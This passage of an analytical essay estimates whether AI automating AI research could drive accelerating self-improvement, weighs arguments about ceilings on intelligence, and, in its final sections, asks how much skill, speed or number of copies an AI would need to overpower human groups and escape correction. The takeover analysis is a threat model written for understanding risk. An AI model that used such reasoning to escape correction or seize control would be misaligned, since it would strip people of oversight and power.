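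The survey figure comes from engineers, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive if experiments still need the same chips. An older estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the estimate of 9 percent per point drops to about 3 percent. The calculation also mixes data on two different models, combining a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of Opus 4.8.

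Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing term. They multiply the value of a better model, relative to running more copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes to running models. Existing estimates of that relative value range from 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. To reach the threshold, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers if the value is 0.3, and practically all of it if the value is 0.15. No lab publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small.

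So 9 percent looks more like an upper bound than a best guess for the average since early 2025. That average may be out of date, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also says that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. But it relies on an earlier version of the same calculation, so it adds little independent evidence.

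The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this funding loop to be slower than the research loop, but it could make progress accelerate even if research alone does not.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single index can hide the difference between AI's skill at AI research and its skill at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, so AI could get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grows slowly.

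Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that share falls. Suppose the exponent for efficiency, the r of the previous section, is 1.2, so efficiency is accelerating. If the carry-over falls by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in efficiency, the exponent for broad capabilities is only 0.9, and their growth slows. This could happen if ordinary training is enough for AI to beat people at optimising code, but other kinds of work need data that nobody has collected.

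The line between the two isn't sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. A narrow system might also discover something of general use, like a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

AI is also likely to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose half of a training run's computing power goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can't take the figure past 2. Thorstad's bottleneck therefore applies even within a single training run. A low ceiling on a process's efficiency has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip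 already achieves 50 percent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it.

During a spurt, a lab might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then fall below it again once the easy improvements ran out. METR saw something like this on a small scale when it had AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of exactly where they stall.

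### If AI did all the research

Today's loop is weak partly because AI does only some of the work. Several researchers have estimated what would happen if AI could do all of it while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Only the return to research would then matter and, as in the previous section, progress would accelerate if that return were above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gathers estimates of this return from several fields. The most relevant estimate, for image recognition, is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Others include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures miss gains from techniques applied after the main training and from new capabilities, each of which might raise the return by up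 to a factor of two. After allowing for these gains, Eth and Davidson's best guess is about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and researchers may have needed the extra chips to find better algorithms. The final range is largely a matter of judgement. It leaves open whether software progress would speed up or slow down, and the difference could be large. If the first doubling of software took a month and the return was 3, the next doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If the return was 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last. Even then, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this may be similar to the current pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

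Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues use the average to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, each later one would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

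This calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, which would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's theory, in which λ is at most 1. With the same return but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but it would give people six more months to respond.

The newest calibration, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two quantities that these estimates combine: how many research tasks AI can do and how much work it gets out of each chip. In simpler models, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

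In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to quickly become able to do more tasks and to quickly need less computing power for each one. If AI needs less computing power but can't do more tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. A fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work if AI takes on more tasks without needing less computing power for each. How much the human tasks limit progress depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. With the value Tadepalli uses for this substitution, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited chips. If it could do 90 percent, the limit would be over 350-fold.

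Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where acceleration again requires more than 1. The ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52 respectively. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations that drew values across the uncertainty. This is compatible with the below-threshold result of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the loop is now. Tadepalli examines whether it would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at something like its recent pace. The 49 percent figure also assumes that experiments don't become the bottleneck, because Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers.

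### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of chips for experiments would slow an automated lab less if more thought could make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much labs shift from labour to computing power when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If it is above 1, the two can replace each other fairly well, and a growing population of AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate.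 Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

The two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In the basic version, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs had bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can replace people. The other version counted experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages as models grew, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

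Neither result is strong, because they come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much computing power labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the labs used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting this ratio wrong by a constant factor would have little effect on the results, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both could be distorted. The version with large experiments would be especially affected, since it in effect assumes that the number of such experiments a lab could run never changed.

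Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought cites one reason for optimism about getting around the bottleneck: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed ability to extrapolate only multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant, so the bottleneck returns unless AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating.

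In one calculation by Ho and Whitfill, based on data from labs, computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort, so AI labour can increase only the remaining third. Correcting for this cuts the estimated effective return by about a factor of three, from above 1 to below 1.

### What the labs report

The most striking evidence for a strong loop comes from the labs' own reports. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)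 cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least "collaborates" on over 90 percent of the work.

They also measure how much AI is involved rather than how fast research goes. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an AI can write more code than a person would to do the same job.

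Results are more mixed on measures closer to actual research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about the next step in a research project with those of its human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This result is also self-reported. In the labs' own tests, recent models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Workers outside the leading labs may have weaker tools or less suitable tasks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's figure is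 exaggerated.

The pattern fits the idea of a narrow acceleration fairly well. AI is strongest where a computer can check the result, and a large part of AI research is work of this kind. It is less clear how much of the rest is a real bottleneck and how much could be automated next.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were from universities. Seventeen of the 25 expected roughly the same path, with AI going from assisting programmers to working on its own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and those from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the companies.

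Field and colleagues report that 20 of their 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits*, going by a chart in the same study, counts only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The participants were unusually interested in the subject, because the study found the 182 people it invited partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly by asking participants to recommend others.

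The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as AI improving AI faster and better each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", so a participant could agree that an explosion was coming without expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. The interviews took place before most of the 2026 evidence came out, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

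In a forecasting study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8 percent.

### Measurements that would settle it

Better data would narrow the disagreement a good deal, because several of the disputes above are about quantities that labs could measure now. But *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there isn't yet a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If the models of this process have the wrong form, precise inputs won't make them accurate.

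The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is probably the most valuable input to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress never accelerated when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, and accelerated 85 percent of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Outsiders can't estimate it well because, since 2024, labs have published little about how much computing power they used to train models.

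Labs could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to running models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, because labs use the most capable systems internally before anyone else sees them and existing rules don't specify what to measure.

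A lab could measure what a better model adds to research by giving some teams the new model and leaving the others with the old one for a few months. A 15 percent difference is small compared with the usual variation between research teams, so the trial would need many teams or two models several index points apart. It would still provide much better evidence than asking engineers how productive they feel.

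Resolving the dispute over experiments would take a different trial, in which a lab randomly varies how much labour and computing power each team gets. Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, but a lab could use AI agents instead. Ho and Whitfill propose randomised computing budgets, along with studies of how well results from small models carry over to large ones. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, computing power is the bottleneck.

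## Ceilings on intelligence and why their height matters

Measuring the self-improvement loop shows how fast AI might improve, but very little about how far. Even an accelerating loop has to reach a ceiling somewhere. If that ceiling is below the level of capability at which people can no longer correct an AI, they won't lose control in this way, however fast the AI improved. Nobody knows exactly where that level is, and it is presumably lower for a system that has a lot of access and that many people rely on. A ceiling slightly above it would be almost no help, even if it were far below what physics allows.

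### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, and each has a fairly concrete example:

| What sets the ceiling | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars to draw energy from |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer |
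| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste computing power that another kind of program would put to use |
| Training data | Chip specialists pass on skills to apprentices that nobody has written down |
| An earlier stall | Eurisko, an AI program from around 1980, stopped making progress after a promising start |

With Eurisko and its predecessor AM, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build programs that discover new concepts and learn from them. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that they came closer than other early systems to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. So many self-improving programs had stalled at a low level by then that some researchers called the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". These programs stalled because they ran out of discoveries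 they were able to make, far short of any limit set by physics or logic.

Some of these ceilings are firmer than others. A lab that has reached the limits of silicon can try another material, and AI could help with the search. Missing data can sometimes be collected. No AI can pass the limits of intelligence itself. But Ord thinks people too often assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only there, and then imagine an AI that is omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stalled earlier could leave an AI with large gaps in its abilities, and two explosions might end at different levels.

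In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy expects the opposite if intelligence has an upper limit. Self-improving systems would then all reach that limit, look for the smallest program that performs at that level, and end up with the same design. This seems to need a lot of luck, since every system would first have to get past all the lower ceilings on Ord's list.

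### How much room physics and software leave

Yampolskiy points out that all software needs hardware, and that the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity strictly limit what hardware can do. He takes this as proof that achievable intelligence has an upper limit, but accepts that present computers are obviously far from it.

One such limit would allow computers far more energy-efficient than the human brain. According to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second at this limit. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Even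 if each operation erased a hundred bits, a computer working at Landauer's limit could perform 7,000 to 70,000 times as many operations on the same power.

This has little bearing on intelligence, because a machine could use all 7 × 10^21 erasures to shuffle random numbers. It also doesn't limit machines in general, because a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing most of its bits. The calculation mainly rules out the argument that physics leaves no room above the human brain. Whether a machine could use that room to be much cleverer depends on its software.

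The distance to the limits of software also matters more for a fast explosion, because a lab can change its software without building anything. The human brain gives a rough minimum for that distance. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so by Hutter's figures her brain has performed 10^24 to 10^25 operations. Suppose a lab uses 10^27 operations to train an AI that does research about as well as she does. Her brain used 100 to 1,000 times fewer, which suggests that training could become at least that much more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Epoch AI estimated, this is four to six years of progress. If research went ten times as fast, the same progress would take five to eight months.

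These numbers are very uncertain. Estimates of the brain's computing power are crude, and one brain operation may accomplish more or less than one chip operation. Evolution also did some of the work before she was born, and leaving this out makes her learning look more efficient than it was. On the other hand, there's no particular reason to think that the brain learns as efficiently as possible, so the true distance might be much larger.

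### Arguments that self-improvement must stall

Yampolskiy thinks software limits may be the bigger obstacle. Some problems leave no room for improvement once solved, and others are unsolvable however intelligent the program is. Many other problems probably take far too long to solve exactly. For these he expects better approximate solutions to come from more hardware, not more intelligence. Chess seems to be a counterexample. No computer can work out perfect play, but programmers have made chess programs much stronger by improving the software.

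He also reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that seems to leave almost no room for self-improvement. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly without any information from outside. Anyone who has the original program can recreate the thousandth version by running the original and counting to a thousand. So the shortest full description of the *n*th version is longer than the original's by only about the number of bits needed to write *n*. Mathematicians call the length of this description the program's algorithmic complexity, and a million rewrites increase it by around 20 bits.

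The proof is sound, but algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle work out perfect play from them, given an impractical amount of time. A perfect chess player therefore has very low complexity. An AI can improve itself by turning what a short description already implies into something a computer can use quickly, which is most of what a chess programmer does. A real AI would also take in data and run experiments, which Mahoney's result doesn't cover.

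Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that no program can make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was just part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve it all along. By the same reasoning, a child who can't read can never learn to, because learning would be part of how she reads. The argument depends on counting everything a system could become as something it can already do, but people who have to control an AI care about the abilities it gains over time.

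The practical obstacles he describes are more convincing. A system that redesigns itself has to judge whether each new version is better, and it is hard to test for intelligence above one's own level. A change may make it better at chess but worse at poker. Small errors that are harmless at first can accumulate over many versions, like mutations, until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. The system might also find it harder to understand itself as it grows more complex. Any of these problems could stop the improvement early. How serious they are probably depends on the task. A chess program can test its successor by playing against it, even if both are far better than any human, but there is no equally quick test of whether a new version gives better advice about foreign policy.

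### How far people are below the ceiling

A ceiling on intelligence could be reassuring if people were already close to it. Hutter examines this possibility using a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents can get closer to it. Intelligence in this sense therefore has an upper bound, which seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion.

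Hutter doesn't think a bounded score settles whether intelligence has a ceiling, because a bounded score can always be turned into an unbounded one. For example, if *I* is a score with a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. He finds the bounded scale more natural, but notes that a tiny difference near the top might decide who survives or who holds power.

Two systems can both be close to the maximum on some scale and still differ greatly in what they can get done. Suppose one gets each step of a plan right 99 percent of the time, and the other 99.99 percent of the time. If the plan has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first system succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while the second succeeds about nine times out of ten. The contrast would be less extreme in the real world, where there are often chances to correct a mistake.

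Games give clearer evidence of how close people are to the ceiling, because in some games the ceiling is known. Computers have solved checkers, one of Yampolskiy's examples, and it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A careful human expert can often hold that draw, and no future program could do better against her than the best existing one.

In chess, people are much further from the top. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If an engine is 750 points ahead of a human, the human can expect about 1.3 points from a hundred games, the equivalent of two or three draws and no wins. The formula is only approximate for so large a gap. As Hutter explains, a perfect way of playing chess exists, but calculating it isn't feasible, so nobody knows how far above existing engines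 the ceiling is.

This difference would have been hard to guess before computers. People had studied both games for centuries, and the best players of each presumably looked about equally close to perfection. Real tasks are likely to vary in the same way. Forecasting elections might be more like checkers, because so much depends on chance, while finding security flaws in software might be more like chess. If so, how far AI could rise above people depends on the task, and the ceilings that matter for control are those on the skills an AI could use to escape correction.

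There is only indirect evidence about how high the ceiling is for intelligence in general. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top even among possible biological minds. However, he notes that behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to make sense given the person's actual goals, so people may already be nearly optimal at getting what they want. Hutter doubts this but says he can't rule it out.

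### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His main reason was that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute where he works.

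One of Chollet's arguments rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and that we don't live in one. If a coin has come up heads a thousand times, predicting another head does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible sequences, but in the actual world it is an excellent prediction. A method that can learn many kinds of pattern is more general than one that can learn only a few. People could learn enough kinds to walk on the Moon, though evolution hadn't prepared them for it. Yudkowsky seems clearly right, so the theorem sets no ceiling that matters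 in a world with patterns.

Chollet also argues from human history that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky objects that the smartest people have brains of about the same size and design as everyone else's, and that none of them had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. The range of human ability is therefore a poor guide to what is possible, just as nobody could have predicted the Moon landing by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

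Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. It had no access to the vast record of human games that people learn from. So centuries of accumulated culture hadn't brought human players near the ceiling, and a machine could pass them without that culture. But the example is less general than he suggests. Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effect on patients, or a parliament's reaction to a bill, nearly as accurately. Chollet's point that an AI needs information from its surroundings still applies to such problems, and more thinking can replace only part of that information.

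Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about how much experience intelligence can replace. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is always necessary, but notes that "some" might mean three days and not thirty years. Chollet doesn't show which is right. Yudkowsky calls a related mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone standing next to it. Chollet may have identified a real ceiling, since no mind can do more than its information and tools allow. But he gives no reason to think this ceiling is near the level of a clever human. It will also tend to rise as people give AI systems more data, tools and access.

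### Stalling without hitting a wall

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles limit self-improvement itself. There may be little room above human intelligence, people may be unable to build anything that exceeds it, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. A correlation obstacle would keep the acceleration narrow, so that an AI becomes ever better at programming but not at science or waging war. Manifestation obstacles would prevent an explosion that is otherwise possible, and they include disasters, a shortage of resources, and a decision not to go ahead.

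Among the structural obstacles, he considers falling returns perhaps the most serious. In his example, an improvement of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then one of 2.5 percent, and so on. However long this continues, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The shrinking gains create this ceiling, even though nothing in physics or logic forbids a better system. This is the kind of early stall that Hall describes.

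Returns can also fall without creating a ceiling. If each round's gain is 10 percent divided by the round number (10 percent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), capability grows beyond any limit, but it takes more than 600 rounds to double. A process like this can be practically stuck even though it has no ceiling. How fast returns fall can therefore matter more than whether there is a ceiling, since a process with a ceiling can still pass the level that matters in a few rounds.

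Chalmers thinks falling returns are unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion. His comparison between Turing and an average person is weak evidence for this, as Thorstad objected. His stronger argument is that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. The correlation obstacle is also more important than he suggests. If an AI's abilities rise unevenly, only some may pass the level where people lose control, but one may be enough.

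Chalmers expects the most likely obstacle to be motivation, meaning that people or AI systems decide not to build something more capable. That would be a different sort of ceiling, because people could choose its height. Ord mentions some ways to set one, including mandatory pauses at certain levels of capability. Chalmers isn't confident that people could actively prevent more capable AI for long. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't block such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

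### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

It would be very useful to know how high the ceiling is before reaching it. One might hope to see it coming in the data, as growth gradually slows down. The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which Ord uses as an illustration:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Here A is capability, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As A approaches K, growth falls to zero. Suppose capability starts at 1 and would double every year if there were no ceiling:

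| Time | Ceiling at 10 | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 7.8 | 31 |
| 10 years | 9.9 | 506 |

Although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other, the two systems differ by only 4 percent after six months and about 10 percent after a year. An observer with good enough measurements could detect this difference if they knew k exactly, but nobody knows k in advance, and a slightly slower process with a high ceiling looks almost identical at first to a faster one with a low ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 1,000 and capability initially doubles about every 14 months, the curve stays within 1 percent of the left-hand column for the whole first year. By year ten it has reached about 285, compared with 9.9 in that column.

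Now suppose that people lose control when capability reaches 50. With a ceiling of 10, this never happens. With a ceiling of 1,000, it happens after about five years and nine months, when the growth rate is still 95 percent of its starting value. People waiting for a clear slowdown would not have seen one. A slowdown is even harder to see if the loop is also speeding up, because faster research can hide the slowing effect of an approaching ceiling.

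Some ceilings can still be known. The ceiling for checkers follows from the rules, and an engineer can use a chip's design to work out the maximum efficiency of the code that runs calculations on it. Ceilings of this kind come from understanding the task rather than from extending a curve. Nobody yet has that sort of understanding of AI research as a whole, or of most of the skills that matter for control.

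### Many minds under one ceiling

Even a ceiling at exactly human level would limit only individual minds. A perfect checkers program can't get any better, but a thousand copies of it can play a thousand games at once. Hutter observes that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds that reach it can differ only in speed and the information available to them. He also expects copying a mind to be as easy as copying any other software, apart from the memory and computing power it takes to run.

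The number of copies could be large from the beginning, because training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. The AI in the earlier example took 10^27 operations to train. If training lasted three months, the lab's chips must perform about 1.3 × 10^20 operations a second. If running one copy at human speed takes as many operations as a brain does, the same chips can run between 13,000 and 130,000 copies as soon as training ends, each no cleverer than a person.

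Hardware limits how many human-level AIs can run at once. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, points out that if the first one needed its own supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of them within a couple of years, but probably not a million. If it ran on ordinary computers, the number could rise much faster. Making the software more efficient therefore raises the limit.

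More speed is another way around a ceiling on intelligence. Loosemore considers it the more reliable one, since making a mind think more deeply may run into limits that nobody understands yet. Hall imagines human-level software running a thousand times as fast as a person, which could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He expects this within ten years of the first human-level AI, which assumes that hardware speed per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the gain after ten years is only 32-fold. A fast mind would also have to wait for experiments, and at a thousand times human speed, a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years. Hutter suspects that even a very fast thinker can do only so much with the same few observations.

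It's less clear what a large number of capped minds can do together. Hall thinks that the scientific community has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn, although every scientist in it has one. If so, a human-level AI could get past its own ceiling by imitating a community instead of a person. But Yudkowsky cites a single game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated their moves through an online forum with the help of four chess masters. The game suggests that numbers can't always replace skill, particularly when a task is hard to divide. However, one game is weak evidence, and AI copies could exchange information much faster than people on a forum.

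At least two ceilings matter for human control, one on how capable each AI can be and one on how much work all the copies can do in total. Even if no machine could ever be cleverer than the cleverest person, the supply of chips and electricity would still set the ceiling on total work. People can measure that supply, which they can't yet do for the limits of intelligence.

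## How much advantage it takes to overpower a group of people

An AI that tried to take control from people would face a very large group. The residents of a city specialise, so together they know everything the city needs to get through a day, though none of them knows all of it. People can also be in many places at once, and they own nearly everything, including the power lines that the AI's chips depend on. An AI could therefore be cleverer than every individual person and still be weaker than people as a whole.

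This is a good objection to the idea that the cleverer side automatically wins. How reassuring it is depends on the AI's advantage, because having more people makes up for some advantages much better than for others.

### How advantages scale against a group

Adding people helps least when a single good idea decides the outcome. The group then does roughly as well as its best member, and only if the others recognise the idea. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore adds only 1.7 standard deviations at the top, and no number of people would match an AI well beyond the human range at such a task. Adding people helps much more in a task like searching a forest for a lost child, where twice as many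 people cover twice as much ground and one brilliant searcher makes little difference.

Thinking faster gives a greater advantage than adding the same amount of labour. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does as much thinking in a year as a thousand people. But the thousand people can't divide up steps that have to be done in sequence. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, Thorstad's bottleneck limits the thousand people to about ten times the speed of one, while the fast mind only has to wait for things like experiments and deliveries.

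Copies of an AI can't get around those steps any better than people can. But each new copy knows everything the original knows, while a new employee needs months of training. Copies may also be easier to coordinate than people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form almost 500,000, so large organisations spend much of their effort keeping everyone informed.

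Resources make every other advantage more useful, and people start with nearly all the resources. Most of the disagreement about overpowering a group is about how far an AI's skill, speed and coordination can make up for starting with so few.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999, Kasparov played the game Yudkowsky cites, against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They voted on each move after reading recommendations from four young chess stars, and many also used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

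The game was closer than this suggests. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing it than any other game in his life, and he had been reading the other side's forum. Analysts later proved that the position after move 50 was a draw, but the world team made a losing mistake four moves later.

So the group played far better than its typical member could have. It owed much of this to its organisation. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. But in 1999 one of the four advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in one constantly updated analysis, and grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Having many members helped the team find ideas, but it still depended on a few strong players to choose between them. The process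 was also clumsy. On move 58, when the game was already lost, an email mix-up delayed Krush's advice, and the weaker move won the vote by 49 percent to 44.

Kasparov wasn't much better than the strongest players helping the other side. A player far better than all of them would presumably have had an easier time, at least in a game like chess, where many decent moves can't be combined into an excellent one.

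Companies and states resemble a superintelligence in the breadth of what they know and the amount of work they do, but not in speed or in the quality of a single decision. People sometimes argue that they are already superintelligences, since a company can design and build an airliner and no individual could, and that laws, rivals and employees mostly keep companies under control. But a company usually decides more slowly than a person, and an aircraft manufacturer's staff would lose at chess to a program on a phone.

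A company also needs people to act, and they can refuse an order or report it. An AI that could do the work itself wouldn't face that check. Even with that check, the English East India Company ended up ruling much of India, mostly with Indian soldiers.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess also offers a way to measure how much missing material greater skill can make up for. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has played hundreds of thousands of games starting without one or more of its pieces.

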